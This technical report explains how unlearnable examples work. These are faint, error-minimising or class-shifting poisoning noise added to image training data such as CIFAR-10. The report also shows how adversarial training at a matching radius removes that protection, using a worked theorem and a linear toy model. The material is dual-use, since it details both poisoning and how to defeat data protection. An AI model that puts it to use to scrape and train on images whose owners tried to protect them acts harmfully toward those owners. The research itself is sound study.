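# Why adversarial training defeats shortcut-based unlearnable examples, and how the noise budget governs the trade-off

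## Unlearnable data, shortcuts and adversarial training

Unlearnable examples are training images to which their owner has added faint noise so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary images. The labels stay correct, and people don't notice the noise. Interest in the idea grew out of worry about companies collecting photographs from the internet without asking. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a private company that gathered more than three billion face images to build commercial face recognition models.

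Unlearnable examples can sharply reduce a model's accuracy, but adversarial training can undo most of this protection. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After training on unaltered photographs, the network classified 94.45% of new photographs correctly. Adding error-minimising noise, a common protective noise, to the training photographs lowered this to 24.17%, where guessing would score 10%. Random noise did almost no harm (94.11%), so the damage comes from the design of the noise. Accuracy rose to 84.57% when the network was trained on the photographs with error-minimising noise using adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case altered copies of each image, here with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

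### Loss, accuracy and the size of a change

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, and a loss function measures how wrong that output is as a single number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the picture shows a frog, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over the training images. The gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes, sets the direction of each step. When the loss is close to zero, so is the gradient, and the parameters hardly change.

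Training accuracy is the share of training images that the model labels correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for images kept out of training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers normally split one collection at random, so that both parts come from the same distribution. With protective noise, the distributions differ because only the training part carries the noise, and a model can fit its noisy training images almost perfectly while failing on the test set. Clean accuracy, which the protective noise is meant to lower, is the accuracy on unmodified test images. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on test images that an attacker has altered within a stated limit.

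Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include airplane, cat, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. To check that a result holds at higher resolution, researchers often add a subset of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, usually its first 100 classes. Guessing scores about 1% on both 100-class sets and about 10% on CIFAR-10, so an accuracy of 24% is much further above chance on the 100-class sets.

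A CIFAR image has a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 values in total. Each value runs from 0 to 255, though researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The per-pixel measure of a change, called the maximum norm or $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any one value. A limit of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values change at once, each by at most eight steps up or down. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adopted 8/255 because earlier work on adversarial noise had treated changes of that size as imperceptible, but allowed 16/255 on ImageNet. Much of the later work kept 8/255.

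The Euclidean measure, $L_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total change but not how that change is distributed. A Euclidean budget of 1 permits changing a single value from 0 to 255, or shifting every value in a CIFAR image by about 4.6/255. Noise that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The literature uses both measures, sometimes within one comparison. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compared protective methods at their original budgets, which were 8/255 per pixel for five of them and a Euclidean length of 1 for two others. Comparing two sizes makes sense only when both use the same measure.

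### Protector and trainer

This report calls the party that adds the noise the protector and the party that trains a model on the released images the trainer. Papers use different names, depending on which side their authors worry about. Huang and colleagues present the technique as privacy protection and call the image owner the defender. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues study the same operation as a "delusive attack" on the trainer, so the person adding noise becomes the attacker and the trainer becomes the defender. Liu and colleagues call the data owner the defender and the unauthorised trainer the attacker. They also list availability attacks, generalization attacks and perturbative availability poisons as names for the technique. This report takes the word protector from *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective noise by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026).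 The mathematical problem is the same whether the noise is meant to protect personal photographs or to sabotage a rival's training data.

The protector moves once. Before release, the protector may change every training image $x_i$ by some noise $\delta_i$ of limited size, but the label $y_i$ must stay correct. After release the protector can change nothing and has no say in how anybody trains. The trainer holds the noisy images, without the originals or the noise, and may choose any training method. If $r_p$ is the largest change the protector may make, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, the protector's aim is

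$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{clean test data}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x),y)\big],\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

In the right-hand part, the trainer fits a model to the noisy images. In the left-hand part, the protector chooses the noise that makes the resulting model perform worst on clean images. Yu and colleagues call the direct solution intractable for deep networks, so practical methods approximate the problem or use an easier objective. Error-minimising noise, for example, makes the training loss as small as possible. The formula also assumes standard training, in which the trainer minimises the loss on the images as given. But the trainer acts after the protector has chosen the noise, and can use a different training method that the protector didn't plan for.

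In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 24.17% only when they added it to every training image. When they added noise to 80% of the images and left the other 20% clean, the model reached 86.85%, compared with 84.30% when they trained it on the clean 20% alone. The noisy images added little, which an individual owner could count as success, but they did not stop the model from learning from the clean ones. A single person uploading photographs will rarely be able to alter the whole training set.

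### Shortcuts

The usual explanation for why such a faint change outweighs everything else in the picture is that it acts as a shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data, is easy to learn, and is absent or misleading in clean test data. Shortcuts also arise naturally. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows well on grassland but fail on cows elsewhere, because they learned to rely on the grass. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital's pneumonia rate. An ordinary test set usually doesn't reveal natural shortcuts like these, because the test cows stand on grass too, but protective noise is missing from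 the clean test images, so the failure appears at once.

Yu and colleagues tested how easy the noise is to learn. They took the noise from several protective methods, without the images, and gave each noise pattern the label of its image. A linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise and 91.5% on the hardest noise they tried, against 49.9% on the clean images. They also generated simple linearly separable noise (noise whose classes a linear model can tell apart) without any optimisation, and it lowered clean accuracy as effectively as the elaborate methods did. Generating this noise for ImageNet took seconds instead of dozens of hours.

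A network that learns the noise can drive its loss close to zero with a very simple rule. The gradient is then tiny, so it does little to push the parameters towards recognising the shape of a frog or a truck.

Linear separability does not explain every case, though. Zhu and colleagues point out that linear classifiers trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images still score over 30% on clean ones, while deep networks can drop to 10%. If the noise were only a linear shortcut, linear models should suffer at least as much. Some effective noise is also harder to separate linearly than clean images are, notably autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule computes each pixel's noise from its neighbours. So a shortcut must be easy for the network to learn, but it need not be linear.

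### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was invented for another purpose. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify it, and researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the defence as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_t}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

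For each training image, the inner maximisation searches for the change of size at most $r_t$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these worst-case images. When $r_t=0$, no change is allowed and the formula reduces to standard training.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Starting from some change $\delta^{(0)}$ inside the allowed region, often a random one, the procedure repeats

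$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{r_t}\Big[\delta^{(k)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big].$$

The trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. It uses only the sign because each value has its own limit, and the loss rises fastest when every value moves as far as its limit allows. The projection $\Pi_{r_t}$ then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range. With a radius of 8/255 and a step of 3/255, the change to a value whose gradient stays positive grows from 0 to 3/255, 6/255 and then 9/255, which the projection cuts to 8/255. If the sign flips at the next step, the change falls to 5/255. After a fixed number of rounds, the trainer updates the model on the altered image. Protectors make error-minimising noise with the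 same procedure, except that they subtract the step to lower the loss.

Projected gradient descent finds a high loss but isn't guaranteed to find the highest. Mądry and colleagues looked for higher losses by starting the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so any point with a much higher loss is hard to reach by following gradients. Their best CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate against this kind of attack.

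Suppose the protector of an unlearnable dataset has changed each colour value by up to 8/255, and the trainer also searches changes of up to 8/255. The trainer can then reverse every change, so the region that the inner step searches contains the original clean image. It also contains many images in which the noise points to the wrong class. A model that relies on the noise has a high loss on these images, and the inner step searches for high loss. To lower that loss, the model has to rely on something that a change of 8/255 cannot remove. Tao and colleagues used this reasoning to derive a guarantee about the loss on clean data.

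Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Natural images contain many non-robust features, which help to predict the label but which a small perturbation can reverse, and adversarial training discourages the model from using these as well as the planted noise. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 94.45% with standard training and 85.10% with adversarial training at 8/255. Tao and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 94.62% to 85.18%. The 84.57% on noisy images should therefore be compared with 85.10%, so the noise itself accounts for only about half a point of the loss. The noise still benefits the protector, because a trainer forced into adversarial training ends up nearly ten points below what standard training on clean images would have given. Adversarial training is also slower, because every step of the inner search needs its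 own gradient computation.

### Two radii

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the protection radius, $r_p$, which limits the protector's noise, from the training radius, $r_t$, which limits the trainer's search. It plots test accuracy against the training radius for several kinds of noise. As the training radius grew, error-minimising noise and two other established kinds gradually lost their effect.

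The geometry suggests that when $r_t$ is smaller than $r_p$, the inner step can weaken the noise but cannot always cancel it. Once the two are equal, the inner step can reach the clean image. Raising $r_t$ further is not needed to reach it and should keep lowering clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues observed roughly this pattern on CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean limit, where the noise still worked if the training radius was too small and accuracy fell slightly if it was too large.

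The ratio $r_t/r_p$ of training radius to noise radius is therefore the natural quantity to follow. It is one half when the noise radius is 8/255 and the training radius is 4/255. The geometric argument shows only that the inner search can reach the clean image when the ratio is one. It does not show how far the ratio can fall below one before the noise becomes effective again, or whether that threshold is the same for all kinds of noise.

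## The guarantee, and a model small enough to compute by hand

Once the trainer's inner search can reach the clean image, a guarantee follows in one line. Call the released image $x_i+\delta_i$, where the protector's noise $\delta_i$ has size at most $r_p$. The trainer looks for the change $\delta$, of size at most $r_t$, that raises the loss most. If $r_t\ge r_p$, the search region includes $\delta=-\delta_i$, the protector's own noise with every sign flipped, and adding that change gives back the original image. The highest loss in a region is at least as high as the loss at any one point of it, so

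$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r_t}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+\delta),y_i\big)\ \ge\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i-\delta_i),y_i\big)=\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Suppose the protector raised one pixel value from 120 to 128 and lowered its neighbour from 60 to 55. Changes of −8 and +5 undo both, and both are within the search's limit of 8/255. The search will usually end at a different image, where the loss is higher than at the original, but the inequality only requires the original to be one of the candidates.

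Averaged over all the images, the left-hand side is the adversarial risk on the released data, which is the average loss when every image is moved to its worst position within the radius. The right-hand side is the ordinary risk, which is the average loss on the original images. So if training brings the adversarial risk on the noisy images down to 0.3, the average loss on the clean originals is also 0.3 or less, even though the trainer never saw them.

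### The theorem

Tao and colleagues prove this for whole distributions of data, as Theorem 1 of their paper. They measure how far the released data lie from the original data with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. To compute it, pair every released example with an original example that has the same label, and note the largest gap within any pair. The distance is the smallest value that this largest gap can take over all possible pairings. If the protector moved no example by more than $\epsilon$, the distance is at most $\epsilon$. The theorem states that for any classifier $f$, any original distribution $\mathcal D$ and any released distribution $\widehat{\mathcal D}$ within distance $\epsilon$ of it,

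$$\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D)\ \le\ \mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal D}),$$

where $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary risk and $\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial risk at radius $\epsilon$.

The proof first uses the symmetry of distance. If the released data lie within $\epsilon$ of the originals, the originals also lie within $\epsilon$ of the released data. The adversarial risk on the released data equals the highest ordinary risk on any dataset within $\epsilon$ of them, because moving each example to its worst position within $\epsilon$ produces the worst such dataset. The original data are one of these datasets, so the ordinary risk on them is at most the adversarial risk on the released data.

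The argument holds however the protector computed the noise, so it covers methods that came after the paper. It also covers a protector who alters only some of the images. The noise limit can be per-pixel or Euclidean, provided the protector and the trainer use the same measure. The argument assumes that the labels are correct and that the training set is a shuffled collection of separate examples. Tao and colleagues point out that if the trainer used the examples in a fixed order, the protector could exploit that order too, but they leave that case aside.

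The theorem also bounds the classifier's error rate. If the loss is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise, the share of original images that the classifier gets wrong is at most the share of released images that it could be made to get wrong by a change within the radius. Cross-entropy gives a looser bound. A misclassified image has a probability of at most one half on its correct label, so its loss is at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. An average adversarial loss of 0.1 on the released images therefore limits the error rate on the originals to about 14%.

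Adversarial training has to search for the worst change, since random changes of the same size do very little. Tao and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 images carrying noise of up to 8/255 that pushed each image towards another class. ResNet-18 reached 15.70% clean accuracy with standard training, 17.32% when the trainer added random noise of up to 8/255, and 84.18% with adversarial training at the same radius. A random change to 3,072 values has almost no chance of lining up with the protector's noise, and on average it leaves that noise unchanged.

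### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds the risk on the original images by the adversarial risk on the released ones, but it doesn't show that the adversarial risk will be small. If the trainer chose a radius of 128/255, the search could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing in the worst case. The bound would still hold, but it would be useless. It is also weak at ordinary radii. A network that scored 46% under attack on the released images, as Mądry and colleagues' best one did on ordinary CIFAR-10, would have a guaranteed accuracy of only 46% on the originals, while adversarially trained networks in practice reach about 85% on clean test images. The theorem explains why accuracy cannot collapse while the adversarial risk is low, but it doesn't account for most of the accuracy recovered in practice.

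The bound also applies to the true worst-case loss, which projected gradient descent only approximates. The loss measured during training may be lower, and if the noise kept the search from finding high-loss points, the measured loss could even fall below the loss on the clean images. Tao and colleagues suggest certified training, which uses a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, as a way to get a firmer guarantee.

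They also name generalisation as a limitation. The inequality for single images applies only to the originals of the images the trainer holds, so accuracy on new clean test images still depends on how well the classifier generalises. If noise keeps clean accuracy low even though the two radii are equal, it must therefore be keeping the adversarial loss high, misleading the approximate search, or harming generalisation.

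When the training radius is smaller than the protection radius, the adversarial risk no longer bounds the risk on clean images, only the risk on partly cleaned ones. With $r_t=4/255$ and $r_p=8/255$, the search can subtract half of the noise, so the adversarial risk is at least the ordinary risk on images that carry the other half. If half-strength noise still misleads a classifier, the adversarial risk can be low while accuracy on clean images stays poor. When the training radius is larger than the protection radius, the theorem still applies, but the bound is looser because the search region includes more images unrelated to the originals.

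### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

To explain how adversarial training keeps a classifier from relying too much on non-robust features, Tao and colleagues study a toy problem simple enough to solve exactly. They solve it for a training radius equal to the protection radius, which the theorem covers, but the same method also gives the accuracy at smaller radii, which the theorem doesn't cover. Each example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features. The first feature is strong and follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The other $d$ features are weak, each with the same standard deviation but mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is much smaller than 1. The strong feature represents a frog's shape, which no small change can erase, and the weak ones represent the non-robust features.

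The protector may change each feature by up to $r_p=2\eta$. That is just enough to flip a weak feature's mean from $+\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which points to the wrong class, or to exaggerate it to $3\eta y$. The protector leaves the strong feature unchanged because a shift of $2\eta$ would hardly affect it.

This example uses $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$, so $r_p=0.02$. Tao and colleagues plot accuracy curves for the same $\sigma$ and $\eta$, with $d$ up to 10,000. The percentages below were calculated from the formulas, not read from those curves, and can be checked with a table of the normal distribution.

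The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.4% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 weak features has mean $100y$ and standard deviation 100. Dividing that sum by 100 gives a feature $B$ with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, the same mean and standard deviation as the strong feature $A$. $A$ and $B$ each identify the class 84.1% of the time on their own. The best classifier for clean data takes the sign of $A+B$ and is right 92.1% of the time.

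The protector moves each weak feature by 0.02, a fiftieth of its standard deviation. That shift is too small to notice in any single feature, but it moves the mean of $B$ from $y$ to $-y$, a change of two standard deviations. Likewise, the trainer's search with a radius of 0.01 can move $B$ by 1 but $A$ by only 0.01, which is negligible.

### The best robust linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products up and predicts the sign of the total. Suppose feature $i$ has mean $m_i y$ in the training data. The total, multiplied by the correct label, then has mean $\sum_i w_i m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, and the classifier is right whenever this product is positive. An attacker who may change every feature by up to $r_t$ does most damage by pushing each one against its weight, which takes $r_t|w_i|$ off the total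 for every feature. Accuracy under this attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i-r_t\sum_i|w_i|}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

The best weights make this fraction as large as possible. If a weight has the same sign as its feature's mean, the feature contributes $|w_i|\,(|m_i|-r_t)$ to the numerator. For a feature whose mean is no larger than the radius, that contribution is zero or negative, while any weight on it increases the denominator. Its best weight is zero. For the remaining features the fraction is largest when each weight is proportional to $|m_i|-r_t$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both cases fit in one formula:

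$$w_i=\operatorname{sign}(m_i)\,\max\big(|m_i|-r_t,\ 0\big).$$

So adversarial training shrinks every mean by the training radius and drops any that reach zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derive the same rule for per-feature limits in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. At $r_t=0$ the weights equal the means, which gives the best classifier under standard training. The rule gives the best classifier only among linear ones. Tao and colleagues consider only linear classifiers because the nonlinear case is hard to solve for per-feature limits.

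Without an attack, the accuracy on clean data is $\Phi\big(\sum_i w_i\mu_i\,/\,\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\big)$, where the weights $w_i$ are learned from the noisy means and $\mu_i$ are the means of the clean data.

### The accuracies

With standard training on the reversed data, the weak features have mean $-0.01y$ and the classifier becomes the sign of $A-B$. It is right on 92.1% of the released data, so a trainer who tested it on a held-out part of those data would see no problem. On clean data, $A$ and $B$ both have mean $y$, so their difference has mean zero and accuracy is exactly 50%.

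Exaggerated data do much less harm. The weak features have mean $0.03y$, the classifier becomes the sign of $A+3B$, and its accuracy on clean data is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{10})$, or 89.7%. The classifier gives $B$ too much weight, but $B$ is still positively correlated with the correct label.

Adversarial training changes the weights according to the formula. At a radius of 0.02, the exaggerated weak features keep a weight of $0.03-0.02=0.01$ and the strong feature keeps 0.98. The table gives the accuracy on clean data, in percent.

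| Training radius | Trained on clean data | Trained on reversed data | Trained on exaggerated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 92.1 | 50.0 | 89.7 |
| 0.005 | 91.0 | 67.2 | 90.3 |
| 0.01 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.02 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

On the reversed data, accuracy rises from 50% to 84.1% as the radius grows to 0.01, where the threshold has removed every weak feature and only the strong feature $A$ is left. A larger radius shrinks the weight on $A$, but rescaling the only remaining weight doesn't change any prediction, so accuracy stays at 84.1% until the radius reaches 1, where the threshold removes $A$ as well.

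On the exaggerated data, a radius of 0.02 almost exactly cancels the protector's shift. The weights, 0.98 and 0.01, are close to those of the best clean classifier, and accuracy returns to 92.1%. At 0.03 the weak features vanish and accuracy falls by eight points. Tao and colleagues prove that, for any $\eta$ below one third, training at a radius of $2\eta$ beats standard training for both directions of the shift.

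The first column shows how much accuracy the method loses when there is no noise to remove. Adversarial training at 0.01 gives 84.1% on both clean and reversed data, so once the radius reaches 0.01 the reversal causes no further loss. The whole eight-point loss comes from the training method. The threshold depends only on the size of a feature's mean, and a planted mean of $-0.01$ is the same size as a natural mean of $+0.01$, so any radius that removes the false signal also removes useful features that are equally weak. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gives nearly equal accuracy with and without error-minimising noise, which fits the same pattern.

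The toy problem illustrates the theorem. Standard training on the reversed data produces the sign of $A-B$ as its classifier, which has an error of 7.9% on the released data. An attacker with a radius of 0.02 can lower $A$ by 0.02 and raise $B$ by 2, which increases that error to 50.6%. The classifier's error on clean data is 50%, just under this bound. With a radius of 0.01, half the protection radius, the adversarial error is only 24.2% while the clean error is still 50%, so the bound fails. Training at 0.01 still restores accuracy to 84.1%, because the best robust classifier at that radius ignores $B$. Recovery is therefore possible below the protection radius, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

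### Why half the protection radius is enough here

In the reversed column, a training radius of half the protection radius suffices, but that ratio is specific to $r_p=2\eta$, which Tao and colleagues chose "for mathematical convenience". If a feature has mean 0.01 and the protector shifts it by 0.02 in the opposite direction, the first 0.01 cancels the true signal and the second 0.01 creates a false one. The trainer only has to remove the false signal.

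In general, reversal leaves a false mean of size $r_p-\eta$. If the protection radius were 0.05 with $\eta$ still 0.01, the reversed weak features would have mean $-0.04y$. Accuracy after standard training would fall to 23.3%, well below guessing, and the trainer would need a radius of 0.04, or 80% of the protection radius. This percentage approaches 100% as the natural features become weaker relative to the protection radius.

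If the protector instead exaggerates the weak features, the shift adds to their natural mean, so they keep influencing the classifier until the radius reaches $r_p+\eta$, here 0.03. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* for a version of the problem in which the protector also shifts the strong feature. They show that at any smaller radius the classifier still uses every weak feature, which matters more for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

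A protector can also plant a signal where the clean data have none. To model this, we replace the weak features with 10,000 features that have mean zero on clean data, and the protector shifts each by $0.02y$. Only the strong feature now predicts the label on clean data, so the best possible accuracy is 84.1%. Standard training on the noisy data gives 67.3%. A training radius of 0.01 raises this to 75.9%, and only a radius of 0.02, equal to the protection radius, restores it to 84.1%.

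With the same noise budget of 0.02, the training radius that removes the planted signal is 0.01 if the noise opposes a natural feature, 0.02 if it adds a new one, and 0.03 if it reinforces an existing one. The ratio of training radius to protection radius is a useful guide, but even in a problem this simple, no single ratio marks the point of recovery.

### Where the toy problem and real networks part

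The toy problem correctly predicts which of the two attacks does more damage. In Tao and colleagues' 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean protection radius of 0.5, noise that pushed images towards another class cut the clean accuracy of VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, from 93.0% to 38.7%. Noise that reinforced the correct class cut it to 72.9%.

With these settings, tripling the weak means never lowers accuracy by more than about 3.5 points, whatever the number of weak features. With 10,000 weak features, accuracy would stay above 84.1% even if the protector exaggerated their means without limit, because those features reach that accuracy on their own. Error-minimising noise also reinforces the correct class, yet it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 70 points, so this small model does not account for the size of the damage.

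One reason for the gap is that an exaggerated feature in the toy problem is still a true feature. Noise on real images can create patterns that clean images lack, so it is more like the planted features with mean zero. But even those don't explain a collapse. The toy classifier weights every feature in proportion to its strength, so it always keeps some weight on the strong feature. Deep networks seem to ignore some features entirely. When Tao and colleagues added the same faint random pattern to every image of a class, the network appeared to rely on the patterns alone, although the images still held plenty of natural features. They link this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn a few easy features and miss the rest.

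Zhu and colleagues trained six models on noisy CIFAR-10 images, ranging from a linear classifier to ResNet-18, and found that the noise reduced accuracy more in the deeper and more complex models. They argue that a linear classifier works directly on the pixels, where the protector's budget keeps the change small, while each further layer of a deep network can amplify a small change in its input. A linear toy problem has no such layers, so it leaves out part of what makes the noise effective.

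The toy problem is also a poor guide to Euclidean limits. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for two equally common classes of this kind, the classifier that best resists Euclidean changes is the best ordinary classifier. The radius shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so no feature drops out. On the reversed data, a trainer using a Euclidean radius would therefore stay at 50% accuracy until the radius reached $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, the distance from the origin to the class mean. Beyond that point, no classifier can beat guessing in the worst case. The reversing noise has a Euclidean length of 2, so a trainer who used that radius would learn nothing. Theorem 1 still holds there, but the adversarial error is at least 50%, so the guarantee is useless.

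Euclidean adversarial training works well on real images. In the experiment with noise that pushed images towards another class, training at a radius of 0.5, equal to the protection radius, raised VGG-16's accuracy from 38.7% to 86.0%. Natural images must therefore differ from the toy data in a way that lets Euclidean adversarial training suppress the planted signal while sparing much of the real one. The toy data have equal, independent noise in every feature, and under that assumption a Euclidean limit does not favour any direction.

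## Error-minimising noise: accuracy returns as the training radius grows

In the toy problem, a linear classifier stopped using a planted signal once the training radius passed a threshold. Two groups have trained deep networks on images with error-minimising noise at several radii, which allows a similar test. Huang and colleagues, who introduced this noise, assumed that a network still has something to learn from an image with a high loss. If so, noise that brings the loss of every image close to zero should leave the network with almost nothing to learn.

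### Making the noise

The protector computes the noise with a crafting model $f_\theta$, a network that serves no other purpose, by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_p}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The protector makes error-minimising noise by alternating between two steps that both lower the loss, whereas the inner step of adversarial training raises it. In each round of the version that Fu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, the protector takes 128 images, keeps the crafting model fixed and changes the noise on each image in ten steps of 1.6/255 per pixel value to lower the loss, never letting the noise exceed 8/255. The protector then keeps the noise fixed and updates the model, a ResNet-18, on the noisy images. After 5,000 rounds, or about 13 passes through the training set, the protector freezes the model and uses it to compute the final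 noise for every image. The whole process takes 0.4 hours.

The alternation matters because moving the noise exaggerates whatever pattern the model already associates with the label, and updating the model strengthens that association. Tao and colleagues tried the noise step alone, perturbing each CIFAR-10 image within 8/255 to lower its loss on a fixed network trained on clean images. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images still reached 61.35% clean accuracy, whereas published figures for the alternating procedure at the same radius range from 13% to 24%. The experiments differ in other details, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

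The noise remains easy to learn after the protector adds it to the images. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the noisy images, and it reached 99.37% training accuracy, compared with 47.99% on the clean ones.

### Why standard training stops at the noise

With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the correct class is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The derivatives for the other classes are their probabilities, which add up to $1-p$. Every parameter's gradient is a weighted sum of these derivatives, so it shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. The factor $1-p$ falls from 0.9 at $p=0.1$ to 0.001 at $p=0.999$.

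A network trained on clean images also ends with a loss near zero, so a low loss alone doesn't explain the damage. The damage depends on which features the network has learned by then. For example, suppose a classifier with two weights gives the correct label a score of $10u+v$, where 10 is the size of a planted pattern and 1 the size of a real image feature, and a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-(10u+v)})$. Both weights start at zero. The gradient for each weight is $1-p$ times the size of its feature, so gradient descent raises $u$ ten times as fast as $v$, and the score is always $101v$. When the score reaches 6.9, $p$ is 0.999 and training has practically stopped, but $v$ is only 0.068. A clean image lacks the pattern, so its score is 0.068 and the correct label gets a probability of 0.517, barely above chance. Without the pattern in the training images, $v$ would have had to reach 6.9 to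 give the same loss.

In this effect, called gradient starvation, the features that lower the loss fastest leave too little gradient for the network to learn the others. Tao and colleagues suggest gradient starvation and simplicity bias as possible reasons why their networks ignored plentiful natural features.

The experimenters also used a dataset that another group had built to demonstrate simplicity bias. Each image has a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. In one class the digit is always a zero and the photograph a car, and in the other the digit is a one and the photograph a truck. VGG-16 reached 99.9% test accuracy with standard training. When they randomised the digits and left the photographs unchanged, accuracy fell to 49.1%, about chance, which shows that the network had not used the photographs even though they were enough to tell the classes apart.

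Error-minimising noise has the same effect within a single dataset. Zhu and colleagues added it only to the airplane photographs in CIFAR-10. The resulting network recognised 2.2% of clean airplanes, compared with 95.9% without the noise. Its accuracy on the other nine classes was 95.4%, so it could still learn from photographs. For airplanes, it learned the noise instead because that was easier.

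### Image features come first

In the two-weight example, the image feature starts growing at the same time as the planted one and then stalls. Real networks go on to lose what they had learned. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tracked a ResNet-18 through standard training on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Over the first few epochs (passes through the training set), training and test accuracy rose together, so the network was learning features that also occur in clean images. After the third epoch, training accuracy shot up and test accuracy dropped sharply. The same pattern appeared with ResNet-50 and a wider network, and on CIFAR-100. These curves are for a variant of error-minimising noise that Fu and colleagues designed to resist adversarial training, so they are only indirect evidence about the original kind.

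The loss of image features seems to begin in the early layers. Dang and colleagues copied either the first two or the last two blocks of layers from a network trained on clean images, froze them and trained the rest on noisy data. Clean accuracy was higher with the early layers frozen. In a network trained normally on noisy data, the average gradient in an early layer also quickly fell to a low level, as expected under gradient starvation.

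The group slowed learning in the early layers to keep the image features. After each epoch they measured how tightly the network's activations clustered by class, because tight clustering is a sign that the network is learning the noise. If the clusters were too tight, they went back to the previous epoch and lowered the early layers' learning rate. On the resistant variant, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 21.86% to 82.11%, and accuracy fell again when they returned to ordinary training partway through. On ordinary error-minimising noise the gain was smaller, from 19.93% to 58.63%. The procedure does not use worst-case search or try to remove the noise from the images. The noisy photographs therefore still contain much that a network can learn, but standard training fails to retain it.

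### What the inner step does

The two-weight example also shows how the inner step of adversarial training restores the missing gradient. Suppose this step removes the planted pattern completely. The score falls from 6.9 to 0.068, the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.66, and the factor $1-p$ rises from 0.001 to 0.48. The gradient on the image feature's weight $v$ becomes about 480 times as large, while the gradient on $u$ is zero because its feature is zero. As long as the inner step can remove the pattern, only the image feature can lower the loss.

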